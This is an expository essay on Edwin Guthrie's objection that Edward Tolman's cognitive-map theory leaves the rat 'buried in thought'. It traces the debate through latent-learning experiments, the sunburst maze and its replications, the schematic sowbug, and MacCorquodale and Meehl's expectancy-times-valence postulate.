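# The objection that cognitive-map theory leaves the animal buried in thought

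## What did Guthrie mean by a rat "buried in thought"?

In 1935, Edwin Guthrie, a psychologist at the University of Washington, published the "buried in thought" objection to Edward Tolman's theory of learning. Tolman (1886–1959), a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had based the theory on experiments with rats in mazes. He held that a rat that has explored a maze has learned facts about it, such as which turn leads to which alley and where the food is. Guthrie objected that a theory of this kind describes what the rat knows but not what it will do. In his view, Tolman had not explained how the knowledge leads the rat to move.

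Tolman's best-known term for such knowledge, the cognitive map, dates from 1948. Guthrie was attacking an earlier vocabulary of signs and expectations, but his objection also applies to maps, because an animal can have a complete map and stand still.

### Two accounts of what a rat learns

Guthrie and Tolman were both behaviorists, who took observable behavior, rather than people's reports about their own minds, as the evidence of psychology. They disagreed about what an animal acquires when it learns. Guthrie belonged to the stimulus-response school, and *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how it was one of the two camps that dominated learning theory in the first half of the twentieth century. On the stimulus-response view, an animal learns connections between stimuli and responses. The sight or feel of a corner in a maze comes to trigger a particular turn, and a practised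 run is a string of such turns. Clark Hull of Yale, who gave the view its most complete form, added that a connection grows stronger when the response reduces a need, as when a lever press brings food to a hungry rat.

Guthrie did without that addition. His whole theory rests on a single principle, that if a combination of stimuli has accompanied a movement, the movement will tend to follow when that combination occurs again. Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle* gives his 1952 wording. Guthrie pointed out that the principle does not mention reinforcement or pleasant effects. Psychologists call this a contiguity theory because stimulus and movement need only occur together for the animal to learn.

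He also had a strict idea of what an explanation is. According to the encyclopedia entry *Guthrie, Edwin R*, he thought the most illuminating explanations were summaries of observable sequences, which tell us what we can reasonably expect to see next in given circumstances. Following David Hume, he gave up the idea that a cause is a force that pushes events along. A theory that goes from an observable stimulus to an unobservable state of mind and stops there fails this test, however accurately it describes the state.

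Tolman had found John Watson's behaviorism a relief from the study of introspective reports, but he thought Watson's stimuli and responses were too small and too isolated. In a recollection that Goodman quotes, he wrote that a rat running a maze must be learning "a lay-out or pattern". He developed this idea in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). The animal learns what a given action leads to in a given place. For example, a right turn at one junction leads to the next junction, and a left turn there leads to food. This learned state is an expectancy, and the stimulus that activates it is a sign. Tolman called the whole a "sign-gestalt expectation" (*Gestalt* is German for a form or pattern). In *Edward Chace Tolman*, Ritchie (1964) counts among Tolman's main achievements exposing the confusions in two widely held beliefs, that learning requires reward and that every learned association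 links a stimulus to a response.

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram (1960), in *Images and Plans*, quote Tolman's later statement that the brain is more like a map control room than an old-fashioned telephone exchange. In an exchange, each incoming call goes straight to an outgoing line, whereas the staff of a control room first work the incoming reports into a tentative map of routes and places, which then determines which response, if any, goes out.

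Tolman, in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), insisted that an expectation requires neither words nor consciousness and is just a "set", or readiness, for a certain sequence of objects. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that even the maps of 1948 were metaphors for causal relationships, and that readers have been wrong to take them for inner pictures of a maze. He cites a 1959 statement in which Tolman calls his concepts an aid to thinking, meant to help him predict behavior from the conditions that the experimenter varies. If Delmore is right, Guthrie's complaint becomes more serious, because a concept that stands for something real in the brain might be worth having even if it predicted little by itself, but one that exists only for prediction would not be.

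### Latent learning

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik published the experiment that gave Tolman's side the most support, in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*. Hugh Blodgett, who took his doctorate under Tolman, had reported the same effect a year earlier. Tolman and Honzik used larger groups and a longer maze with fourteen T-shaped junctions. At each junction, one arm led on and the other was a dead end. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the rats were hungry and each made one run a day. Each entry into a dead end counted as an error.

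Tolman and Honzik divided the rats into three groups. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and another never did. The third found no food there for the first ten days, but did from day 11 onward.

The error curves appear in nearly every introductory textbook. In the account that goes with Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, the rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors from day to day, while the rats that never found food went on making many. The rats that first found food on day 11 looked much like the unfed ones up to that point. On day 12 their errors dropped sharply, and they now did as well as the rats that had found food since the start. (The drop comes on day 12 because a rat met the food only at the end of its run on day 11, when it had already made that day's errors.)

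The rats went from performing poorly to performing well after a single meal. If food had to build up the correct connections one run at a time, one meal could hardly have done what took the always-fed rats more than a week. Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it until there was food at the end. Learning that does not appear in behavior until a reward makes it useful is called latent learning.

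Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed how 48 introductory textbooks from 1948 to 2004 treated latent learning. One of the persistent errors he lists is the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that reinforcement is unnecessary for learning. The unfed rats did improve a little, which *Tell me why*, a recent article on memory, attributes to getting out of the maze being a small reward in itself. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Karn and Munn compared five groups of rats. One group found reward in the maze from the start. Of the others, some first explored the maze and some only got used to confinement, and the design of this early phase had a significant effect on how the rats learned once reward was introduced. The safer conclusion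 is that rats can learn a good deal about a maze without food at the end of it, and without showing that they have.

That is enough to separate learning from performance, and Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* presents the experiment under that heading. Learning is the change in what the animal has available, while performance is what it does on a given day. An animal may therefore have learned something even if its performance hasn't improved.

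The distinction protects Tolman from one objection but exposes him to another. The late-fed rats' knowledge of the corridors can hardly have changed much between day 11 and day 12, yet their behavior changed a great deal. Knowledge of the layout therefore cannot explain the difference. Tolman never claimed that it did; on his account, the rats now had a reason to avoid the dead ends. But then even a perfect theory of what rats learn also needs a theory of when and how they use it.

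### The passage

Guthrie's remark comes from *The Psychology of Learning*, a textbook he published in 1935 and revised in 1952. Miller, Galanter and Pribram quoted the passage at length and thought the criticism had never received an adequate answer. The phrase is Guthrie's, though some reference works, including New World Encyclopedia's *Edward C. Tolman*, credit it to Hull, Tolman's most prominent opponent.

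In Tolman's theory, a sign stands for something further on, as the look of one alley may stand for the food box beyond it. Guthrie says that these signs bring about realization, cognition, judgment, hypotheses and abstraction in the rat, but do not "occasion action". The list is a little mocking, but its purpose is to name conditions that a rat could be in while sitting motionless at the start of the maze. Guthrie rejected the idea that causes push their effects, so by "occasion" he means only that a definite kind of movement regularly follows the sign, and as he reads Tolman, the theory doesn't supply that movement.

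Guthrie then accuses Tolman of having "neglected to predict what the rat will do". He meant that expectancies are not enough to predict behavior, which is a different complaint from the familiar behaviorist protest against minds in animals. In *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), he denied that he found Tolman's description incorrect, and he wrote that "things do become signs of things to come". He also had no objection to the word "expectation", provided that Tolman did not credit animals with expectations that involve language. His objection therefore applies even if one grants Tolman every expectancy he asks for.

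A rat that expects food at the end of the left-hand alley might run left, but it might also fall asleep because it has just eaten, or stay put because something in the alley has frightened it. An observer who knew only what the rat expected could not say which it would do. To predict a left turn, he would also need to know what the rat wants, and have a rule for inferring the turn from the want and the expectancy together.

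Guthrie then writes that "the rat is left buried in thought", but he limits the claim to Tolman's theory with the words "so far as the theory is concerned". The real rats at Berkeley ran to the food box and ate. Guthrie's point is that Tolman knew this from watching them and could not count it as something he had deduced. Guthrie therefore adds dryly that reaching the food is the rat's concern and not the theory's. A reader who answers that hungry rats obviously go where they know food to be is using common sense to supply the step that Guthrie found missing.

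### The rats that pulled a string

Two years after the book appeared, Tolman and Guthrie debated the issue using the case of rats that learn to pull in a pan of food by a string. Tolman had argued in the *Psychological Review*, using an experiment by McCulloch and some observations of his own, that the sign-gestalt account fitted the rats and conditioning did not. Guthrie wrote a short rejoinder in the same journal.

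Guthrie retells how an experimenter trained a hungry rat to pull in a pan of food by a string. The rat first eats from the pan. The experimenter draws the pan slowly away, and the rat clutches at it and pulls it back. After several repetitions, the experimenter draws the pan, with a string attached, out of the rat's reach. The rat scrabbles for it and sometimes catches the string in its paws or mouth and pulls. The experimenter gradually increases the distance until the rat will pull in a pan from 50 centimetres away, which it would not have done before the training.

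Tolman had argued that a conditioning theorist must treat the food as the original stimulus and eating as the original response, with the string as the new stimulus that takes over from the food. The learned response should then be eating, or something close to it. But the rat pulls the string, which is nothing like eating. Guthrie called this a "very curious" analysis. He pointed out that the untrained rat already has at least five dependable reactions, among them pulling back a pan that is sliding away from under its foot and seizing a string that somebody jiggles. The experimenter uses these to get the rat to pull while it is hungry, the string is in view and the pan is out of reach. By the contiguity principle, once the rat has pulled under those circumstances, it will pull under them again without enticement.

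On this account, food preserves the rat's string-pulling by taking the animal out of the situation before another movement can become attached to it, not by strengthening anything. Hunger was part of the situation in which the rat pulled, and it ends when the rat eats its fill. The rat then has no chance to do something else while hungry and in sight of the string, so it pulls again the next time it is hungry and sees the string, perhaps weeks later. If the string is very long, the rat tires or gets distracted and does something else with the string still in front of it, and the connection dissolves.

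Guthrie then turns to how Tolman explains why the rat pulls. Tolman called the expectation an intervening variable, a quantity that the theorist places between the conditions and the behavior. Guthrie says that to get from the expectation to any actual movement, Tolman "devises a new principle of learning". Roughly, the principle is that an animal with an expectation, if suitably motivated, tends to behave toward the nearer object in whatever way will get it to the more distant object or keep it away from that object. Guthrie claims that association doesn't need this extra principle because it predicts the behavior directly.

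In his 1935 book, Guthrie complained that Tolman had no prediction to offer. In his 1937 article, he instead quotes the principle from which Tolman derives one and objects that Tolman should need it. The principle is also rather loose. It makes whether the animal acts at all depend on "the proper conditions of motivation", and it refers to the way to get to the food as though there were only one. Guthrie can predict behavior more directly because on his theory the animal learns movements, so nothing has to turn knowledge into behavior. But this ties his predictions to movements that the animal has made before in much the same circumstances, and he admits in the same article that nobody can list all the stimuli that cooperate in producing a response.

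Guthrie's last objection was that he could find no place for mistakes in Tolman's list of the kinds of learning. He had often caught himself reacting to signals in highly inappropriate ways, and the list seemed to him to fit only "very nice and very wise people".

Tolman's reply, received by the journal in November 1937, is brief and good-humored. He agrees with Guthrie "to a surprising extent" and thanks him for the correction that conditioning need not begin with a single stimulus and a single response. He also grants that animals and people learn many stupid things. But if psychology must have one principle, he thinks it will be easier to treat "dumb" conditioning as a lower variety of expectation than the reverse.

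Tolman also brings up latent learning, and here he has a real argument. Guthrie's principle did not require reward, so unrewarded learning alone was no problem for him. But Tolman points out that during the latent period the rats make the correct responses hardly more often than the wrong ones, so a theory that animals repeat the movements they have made gives no reason to expect the sudden improvement that follows. He adds that he suspects Guthrie does not really believe the findings.

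Tolman does not state the extra principle. He comes closest when he describes his impression, which he admits is "pretty awful anthropomorphism", of the moment when a rat first pulls in the string. He says the rat pulls because it has just acquired the expectation, but he does not explain how the expectation leads to the pull, which is what Guthrie had asked for.

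## Is the objection sound?

The objection that Tolman's theory leaves the animal "buried in thought" could mean three different things, and one may be true while the others are false. The first is that the theory predicts no behavior, so that even someone with a complete list of a rat's expectancies could not work out where it will go. The second is that the theory names no mechanism in the animal that leads from the map to movement. The third, and most sweeping, is that knowledge alone could never move anything, because a creature that wanted nothing would have no reason to move, however much it knew. This third charge is about knowledge in general, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what Tolman's theory contained, as it does for the first two.

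Guthrie's own objection was about prediction. Given his view of causes, he had little reason to demand a mechanism, though a reader who believes in inner causes may well want one. He also set a lower standard of prediction than others in the stimulus-response school, asking only what kind of movement to expect. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* reports that Hull and his follower Kenneth Spence wanted to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial.

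### Two definitions of expecting food

For eleven years after Guthrie's book, Tolman had no exact definition of an expectation. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, admitted that the original statements of the theory were "rough and vague". They asked what the sentence "This rat expects food at location L" means.

They found that Tolman's earlier usage implied a definition in terms of the practised path. Suppose that a rat has gone without food for more than twelve hours and has been trained on a path P, and that the experimenter now puts it on P. The rat expects food at location L if it runs down P, and does not expect food there if it doesn't run.

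They took the logical form of this definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought it essential for defining dispositions. Solubility is an example. If someone puts a lump of something in water, the lump is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Let C stand for the test conditions, E for "the rat expects food at L" and R for "the rat runs down P". The definition is then:

C → (E ↔ R)

When the conditions hold, the rat expects food if and only if it runs. When they do not hold, as with a well-fed rat, nobody can conclude from the definition whether the rat expects food. With this form of definition, Tolman and his co-authors also did not have to say what an expectation is. They borrow Carnap's example of physicists, who need to know when a body has an electric charge but do not need to define a charge as a thing for their experiments.

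Tolman and colleagues stated the practised-path definition and then rejected it. Stimulus-response theorists already held that a trained rat acquires a tendency to take its training path when it has a motive to. If an expectation is only this tendency, the two schools differ only in vocabulary, with "sign" for "stimulus" and "expectation" for "response-tendency".

Their replacement adds two conditions. A barrier now blocks P, and other paths lead away from P, one of which points straight at L. A rat expects food at L if, in these circumstances, it runs down the path that points there. The rat has never run that path before, so its training cannot have given it the habit of doing so.

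On either definition, the charge that the theory predicts nothing looks false, because to say that a rat expects food at L is now to say what it will do under stated conditions. Hunger is one of those conditions, so nobody has to guess at the rat's motives. But we cannot tell beforehand that the rat expects food, since the only evidence the definition allows is the run itself, and once the rat has run there is nothing left to predict. To make a forecast, Tolman needed a separate law that rats with a certain amount of training come to expect food at L. Together with the short-cut definition, this law implies that rats with that training will take the short-cut when they find their old path closed. This is a real prediction that could turn out false, but it links training directly to running, and one could state it without the word "expects".

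The short-cut definition also covers very little of what rats do. It does not apply when a hungry rat's usual path is open, as it ordinarily is in a maze. Other experimenters had already tested rats with both the old route and a short-cut open. Two of them, Valentine and Gilhousen, concluded that the rat's choice depended on how fast it was moving when it reached the junction, while Tolman and colleagues thought it depended mainly on whether the rat noticed the new path. Either way, nobody could have derived the choice from the statement that the rat expected food at L.

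### A dilemma about expectancy

If behavior defines the expectancy, there is no gap between what the rat expects and what it does. But then the expectancy no longer explains the behavior. "The rat took the short-cut because it expected food there" comes to mean that the rat took the short-cut because it was disposed to take it.

In the debate about the string, Tolman said that the expectation causes the pull, and he expressly denied that the rat pulls first and gets the expectation afterwards. This makes sense only if the expectation is a state separate from the pull, which the rat is in before it moves. Such a state could explain a great deal, since it might lead the rat to run, climb or swim to the food, depending on what lay in between. But a rat that had just eaten would have the same expectation, so the expectation alone cannot determine what the rat does, and Guthrie's gap between thought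 and action returns.

Psychologists later named these two ways of understanding a theoretical term. *Ambivalent Tolman* (Matsui and Yanagawa, 2026) traces the names to Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl. An intervening variable is only a shorthand for relations between observable events, such as hours without food and speed of running. A hypothetical construct means something more than these relations, as when a theorist supposes that there is a real state inside the animal. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had already complained that Tolman wanted the reality but settled for the shorthand, putting "mere fictitious constituents of a logical system" in place of real characteristics of behavior.

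In their 1946 article, Tolman and colleagues call the expectation a disposition, but they also write that their maze demanded "abstract knowledge of the location of the food". They give the example of a person who reads and believes a sign saying that there is bread in the kitchen. If he is not hungry he does nothing, yet nobody would deny that he expects bread to be there. If he is hungry, his movements will depend on where he starts. Following Bertrand Russell, they say that all these movements have in common is that he responds "appropriately" to the fact that he is here and the kitchen is there. They explain that in a simple case, the closer his path is to a straight line to the kitchen, the more appropriate his behavior is.

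This supplies a rule for getting from knowledge and hunger to a movement, which Guthrie had found missing. The rule is not part of what the person knows about the kitchen, since he can know where the bread is without knowing that he ought to take the shortest way there. It also works only if he wants one thing and distance is all that matters, so it would give the wrong answer for somebody who goes the long way round to avoid a dog. And it doesn't explain how a person, or a rat, finds the shortest way. So the rule helps Tolman answer the charge about prediction, but not the charge about mechanism.

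### The sunburst maze

Tolman and colleagues pointed out that a definition is neither true nor false, since it is only a decision about how to use words. They ran an experiment to find out whether any rat fits the definition, which is a question of fact. Psychologists call the apparatus the sunburst maze, after the paths that radiate from its center.

The experiment used 56 female rats from strains that Robert Tryon had bred for good or bad performance in mazes. In training, a rat crossed a round table top three feet wide and entered a walled alley on the far side. It then turned left, right and right again, and ran down a last five-foot stretch to a food box. The room's only light, a 5-watt desk lamp six inches behind the box, shone back along that stretch. Each rat made the full run five times.

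The next day the experimenters took away the food box and the path to it, blocked the alley, and set eighteen straight paths around the table, ten degrees apart. The sixth pointed almost exactly at where the food had been and ended four inches from the old entrance to the box. Each rat had six minutes to choose a path, and a choice counted when the rat had run to the end. The six paths furthest to the left were only two feet long because the room was too small, so if a rat chose one of them, the experimenters used its next choice instead.

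Three rats made no choice. They explored all the paths, went back to the middle of the table, and would not leave it except to return to the alley or the starting place, which is close to what Guthrie had described. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36 percent) took path 6, whereas an even spread over the twelve long paths would have put about 8 percent on each. Another nine took path 1, the outermost on the right. Only 9 percent took either of the two paths nearest the old alley. The rats were slow to decide, taking three and a half minutes on average, and they spent much of that time running a foot or so along one path after another and coming back.

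By the short-cut definition, the 34 rats that ran down other paths did not expect food at L. Tolman and colleagues accepted this, and suggested that a few more days of training would have taught them where the food was. Their definition hardly allowed another explanation. A hungry rat might have known where the food had been and still gone elsewhere, because the open table frightened it or because it could see that the box had gone, but it would still count as ignorant. Tolman had used latent learning to distinguish what a rat knows from what it does, and this definition removes that distinction for hungry rats at a closed path.

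Critics have mostly worried about the lamp, since a rat could find path 6 just by heading for the light. Tolman and colleagues had foreseen this. In training the rats had met the light head-on, but on path 6 it reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. On the neighboring paths the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, so a rat that was just drawn to a familiar-looking light should have been nearly as likely to take those. Only five rats did. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats used the light as a landmark to tell where the food had been.

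The bigger problem is that other experimenters have rarely obtained the result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects chose the short-cut most often, and more often than chance would predict, in 17 percent of the experiments. In 32 percent they favoured a path right beside the old one, and in 26 percent they had no preference. None of the six studies from the first twenty years after 1946 found a preference for the short-cut. Two of the groups that failed to find it had copied the original apparatus and training schedule closely. Ritchie, one of the original authors, later gave his rats twenty full runs instead of five and still found no significant short-cutting.

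Duvelle and Grieves doubt that the lamp explains the original result. When later experimenters moved the light, rats did not follow it, and in one circular maze most chose paths leading directly away from both the light and the food. They find no single feature of the 1946 experiment that accounts for its outcome. They also stress that the wider case for cognitive maps rests on other evidence, much of it from the brain.

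The human version bears more directly on Guthrie's objection, because people can report what they know. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had 60 people look for a packet of crisps in a virtual-reality copy of the maze. After seven training runs, they found the old corridor blocked and eighteen new ones open. One group of twenty had a light above the goal throughout. Their median choice was 55 degrees, close to the short-cut at 50, but only 20 percent of them chose the short-cut, against 36 percent of Tolman's rats. The median was 80 degrees, right beside the blocked corridor, both in a second group that had no light and in a third whose light moved before the test.

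Wilson and Wilson then put the participants back in the maze and asked them to point to the goal, and afterwards to draw a plan. The groups did about equally well at both. Most of the plans were fairly accurate, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but the quality of a person's plan hardly correlated with which corridor they had taken. The pointing was rougher, with average errors of around 30 degrees, or three corridors' width. Wilson and Wilson suspect that people worked out their plans only when asked for them. The participants may also have had the knowledge all along and not used it. In either case, people who could draw the route to the crisps did not necessarily take the corridor that led toward them.

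By 1946, then, Guthrie could no longer say that Tolman had made no prediction, though he could have said that the prediction usually failed. The failure does not show whether the rats lacked a map or had one and did something else. A theorist who defines expecting by whether the rat takes the short-cut cannot raise that question.

### Maps as instruments of prediction

The dilemma assumes that Tolman had to choose between defining cognitive maps by behavior and treating them as inner states that cause it. Delmore thinks that he did choose, and that he never meant his maps to be inner states. Tolman rarely mentioned them in the twelve years of his career that followed the 1948 article. A diagram he published in 1949, with a part labelled "Cognitive Map", depicts a person whom punishment keeps from sex and who turns the resulting aggression on outsiders to win social approval. It has nothing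 to do with mazes. Delmore takes the diagram to be a chart of the causes that a psychologist thinks are at work, not something inside the person.

If Delmore is right, the charge about mechanism is misplaced, because an instrument of prediction does not have to resemble what it predicts. But the theory's value then depends on its predictions, which Guthrie had attacked. MacCorquodale and Meehl, whom Delmore cites, made much the same complaint in 1954. They suspected Tolman of using metaphors like the map "to bridge over some very serious axiomatic gaps". The first missing axiom to look for would be one that links what the rat expects to what it does.

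The 1948 article itself is some evidence against Delmore's reading. Tolman wrote there that something like a field map gets established "in the rat's brain", and that this map "finally determines what responses, if any, the animal will finally release". Delmore regards such phrases as loose imagery, borrowed from the diagrams of the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Taken literally, they make a causal claim, but Tolman still does not explain how the map determines the response. Matsui and Yanagawa agree with Delmore about the early Tolman, but they report that in his later years he thought psychology needed hypothetical constructs as well as intervening variables. Yet in 1959 he was still calling his concepts an aid to his own thinking. He may never have made up his mind. He needed to supply a mechanism if the maps were real states of the animal, or better predictions if they were instruments.

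### The same charge against Guthrie

The contiguity principle covers only movements the animal has already made, so Guthrie needed the experimenter to entice the rat into its first pull on the string. In the sunburst maze, the alley is blocked, so the rat can no longer make the movement it learned, and nobody entices it down any particular path.

Tolman and colleagues turned this into a charge against conditioning theory. If a man recognizes the kitchen only as the place where all his usual paths end, he will be "helpless" when those paths are blocked or when he starts from somewhere new, because his conditioning has given him no solution. Such a theory attributes no thoughts to him, but it leaves him as stuck as an animal buried in thought.

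A stimulus-response theorist can answer that animals generalize, meaning they repeat an old response in a situation that resembles the old one. According to Wilson and Wilson, this implies that a rat in the sunburst maze should choose a path next to the blocked alley, because running there is most like what it did before. It might instead choose a path to the left, because its first turn in training was to the left. The prediction about neighboring paths has held in 32 percent of experiments, compared with 17 percent for Tolman's.

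That is a point in favor of the stimulus-response school, though a smaller one than it looks. In one study that Duvelle and Grieves describe, rats with no training on the route also preferred the paths beside it, so habit cannot be the whole explanation. The direction of the first turn made no significant difference across the experiments. Guthrie's principle also does not itself include a measure of resemblance, so it gives no way to decide whether a closed alley with eighteen new paths around it is similar enough to the combination of stimuli in training to produce the old movement, or which new path counts as the same movement. Since Guthrie admitted that nobody can list all the stimuli behind a response, he could have attributed any path a rat took to some stimulus, but only after the rat had run.

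None of this supplies the step that Tolman left out, but it limits how much the objection helps Guthrie. The extent of that limit depends on how often animals make the right movement without having practised it. According to Duvelle and Grieves, animals seldom take a truly novel short-cut. But people make the right movement without practice every day, as when someone who has just read that there is bread in the kitchen walks there from a room where he has never been hungry before.

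## What answers were offered between 1938 and 1960?

In 1960, the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram sided with Guthrie on this point, although they otherwise favored Tolman and the cognitive theorists. In *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, they wrote that they knew of no adequate answer to Guthrie's criticism. They suspected that cognitive theorists had never appreciated how strong the criticism was, because it seems so obvious that a hungry rat that knows where to find food will go there and eat.

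Miller and colleagues thought cognitive-map theory left a great deal unexplained. The gap from knowledge to action looks smaller than the gap from stimulus to action, but they called it "still indefinitely large". They thought Tolman overlooked it because he could so easily infer what a rat knew from watching it run. The rat has to get from what it knows to running, and Tolman's inference does not explain how. Critics already accused cognitive theorists of filling the animal with invisible entities, but Miller and colleagues concluded that a working theory would need even more of them.

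Miller and colleagues also blamed Wolfgang Köhler, the Gestalt psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. Köhler recognized insight by the appearance of a complete solution that fits the whole layout of a situation. Like Tolman, he assumed that an animal that has grasped the layout will behave appropriately. Miller and colleagues had once heard the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley reply that Köhler's position was somewhat like what Lashley had found at a bridge dedication he had just attended at Dyea, Alaska. Nine miles of road, blasted along a series of cliffs, led to a magnificent steel bridge. Lashley walked across it and came to an impenetrable forest, with only a couple of bear trails that led nowhere in particular.

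The story is a little unfair to Tolman, who had been trying to explain how knowledge leads to action since the late 1930s. His attempts were not obscure, since former students and colleagues had included two of them in his *Behavior and Psychological Man* (1961), a collection first published in 1951.

### The function that Tolman left blank

Tolman made his first full attempt at an answer in his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, which he published in 1938 as "The Determiners of Behavior at a Choice Point". A choice point is a junction where a rat can turn left or right, and Tolman wanted to predict what proportion of the turns would be to the left.

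Tolman paired each condition that an experimenter controls with something inside the rat. According to UTEP's *Edward Tolman*, he paired the time since the rat last ate with its demand for food, the kind of goal at the end of the maze with its appetite for that goal, and its record of earlier runs with its hypotheses, Tolman's word here for expectancies. Other pairs cover how well the rat can tell the stimuli apart and how well it can make the movements the maze requires.

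Tolman had already written about demand in 1932, and Ritchie credits him as the first to see that a science of animal behavior must open both purpose and knowledge to experiment. Guthrie's passage about the rat buried in thought omits demand, the part of the theory meant to explain what makes the rat move.

Even with demand included, Tolman needed two kinds of law. The first relates the experimenter's conditions to the state of the rat, for example hours without food to the strength of its demand. An experimenter can establish these laws one at a time, by varying one condition and holding the others constant. The second relates the combination of demand, appetite and hypotheses to a left or a right turn. Tolman called the function that would express these laws f₂, and admitted that he did not have it. For the time being, he proposed to imagine how he would behave if he were a rat with a given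 demand and appetite, and to work out the rules from there.

By 1938 Tolman had identified the missing step and given it a symbol, but he filled it in with the common sense that Guthrie would not accept as part of the theory.

### A creature that turns and advances

A year later Tolman described the schematic sowbug (a sowbug is a woodlouse), an animal that existed only as a diagram with rules attached. The rules determined its movements, so nobody had to imagine being the animal to work out what it would do. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, traces the practice of studying the mind through artificial devices back to the 1930s, before cybernetics, and the sowbug belongs to that period. Miglino, Gigliotta, Cardaci and colleagues (2007), in *Artificial organisms as tools for the development of psychological theory*, point out that Tolman could not have built it with the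 technology of the day. He derived predictions from it and tested them on real animals.

Endo and Arkin (2000), in *Implementing Tolman's Schematic Sowbug*, explain the rules. The sowbug has an arc of light sensors across its front. Suppose that it is hungry, and that a light on its left has gone with food in the past. The sensors on the left give higher readings than those on the right. Two separate processes then use these readings:

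- **Turning.** Hunger scales up the readings, and the larger total on the left rotates the sowbug to the left. This process cannot move it forward. As the sowbug comes to face the light, the need to turn declines.
- **Advancing.** The sowbug also has a hypothesis that the light is food, and the strength of the hypothesis scales the same readings. The total from the left side sets the speed of the right side of the body, and the total from the right sets the speed of the left. The sowbug therefore moves forward while curving toward the light.

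If the light has often failed to lead the sowbug to food, the hypothesis weakens. A hungry sowbug will then turn to face the light but stay where it is. It looks like Guthrie's rat, but the theory predicts when the animal will stand still.

Endo and Arkin programmed the rules into a simulation and then into a robot. The robot turned to face the stimulus and approached it if the hypothesis was strong enough. With a different hypothesis it took a different path, although its surroundings had not changed. This shows that Tolman had specified the step from expectancy to movement completely enough for a machine to carry it out, though not that rats work in the same way. He had not specified that step as completely for the string-pulling rats.

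The 1939 paper was about a habit Tolman had noticed in rats learning to choose between two doors. In the version that *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes, a black door led to a reward and a white door to an empty room. Before choosing, the rats turned their heads from one door to the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the animal seems to try out the doors without going through them.

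A sowbug between two lights should do much the same. Its need turns it toward one of them. Once it faces that light, the need to turn that way declines, and if the hypothesis is too weak to drive the sowbug forward, the other light can turn it back. It swings back and forth until it faces a light whose hypothesis is strong enough to move it forward. The sowbug looks from one light to the other because turning and advancing follow separate rules.

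How much the animal looks back and forth also changes as it learns. *The hippocampus and exploration* summarizes the three phases that Tolman described. At first the rats choose at random and do not look back and forth. Then they look a great deal, and their choices improve. Once they choose correctly nearly every time, they stop looking. A change in the task can make them start again.

More surprisingly, Tolman's rats looked back and forth more while learning an easy choice between black and white doors than a hard one between two similar shades. People judging which of two weights is heavier do the opposite, hesitating longest when the weights are nearly equal. In his 1948 article, Tolman explained that a person in such an experiment has heard the instructions, whereas a rat must first discover that the doors matter, and it discovers this sooner when they look very different. In rats that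 had already mastered the problem, he and Minium found the human pattern, with more looking when the choice was harder.

Tolman believed that during these pauses the rat samples the outcome of each option, and recordings from rat brains have since given the idea some support. Matsui and Yanagawa quote an early paper in which he wrote that an organism can represent the probable results of an act before performing it, and may merely "feel" whether those results would lead it on to further behavior. But sampling adds to what goes on in the rat's head, so Guthrie could have said that Tolman had only buried the animal deeper in thought. Something still has to end the sampling and make the rat act on a favorable result. In the sowbug, the strength of the hypothesis does this.

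The sowbug is simple but has no map, so it can approach only what it can sense. At the first junction of a maze, the food is out of sight, and the right path may begin with a turn away from it. The sowbug's rules don't help there, yet this is the case for which Tolman needed cognitive maps.

### Multiplying expectancy by valence

Two of Tolman's critics, MacCorquodale and Meehl, eventually proposed a candidate for the blank function. They had granted, as Delmore reports, that Tolman's experiments were "embarrassments" for the stimulus-response school, but they found his argument for his own theory obscure. In a 1953 article and a long 1954 chapter, they rewrote his theory as a list of postulates.

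Their expectancy has three parts, written (S₁R₁S₂). S₁ is the situation the animal is in, R₁ is something it can do there, and S₂ is what follows. A rat might have learned that at this corner (S₁) a left turn (R₁) leads to the white alley (S₂). The expectancy grows stronger each time the rat goes through the sequence, whether or not it gets a reward. The postulate that leads to behavior is the activation postulate:

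tendency to make R₁ in S₁ ∝ strength of (S₁R₁S₂) × valence of S₂

Valence is itself the animal's present need multiplied by how strongly the animal has come to connect that need with S₂. A rat that has just eaten has little need for food, so food has little valence for it. A shock has negative valence, which makes the whole product negative, and the rat tends not to make the response.

In Tolman and Honzik's maze, for example, the late-fed rats had learned that one turn at the last junction led to the end box. But the box held nothing they wanted, so its valence was close to zero, and so was the product of expectancy and valence, however strong the expectancy had become. One meal in the box raised its valence, and with it the tendency to take the correct turn.

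MacCorquodale and Meehl needed a further postulate for this case, which they called inference, because the rats might never have made that exact turn and found food straight after it. Under this postulate, if an animal has learned that R₁ leads to S₂ and then meets S₂ together with food, it acquires an expectancy that R₁ leads to food.

The theory was charged with predicting nothing, but with the product rule it can predict behavior, at least when a rat chooses between two turns it knows. The rule also implies that the most sweeping charge, that knowledge alone could never move anything, is correct, because when valence is zero, no amount of expectancy will produce a tendency to act. This need not embarrass a follower of Tolman, since the distinction between learning and performance already implied it.

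The rule can be so short because the expectancy already includes a response, so the rat does not have to work out which movement would get it to the food. This makes the gap between knowledge and action easier to close, but it gives up much of what was attractive about a map. The rats in the sunburst maze had never run the short-cut, so the theory would need another postulate to explain how they got an expectancy for it.

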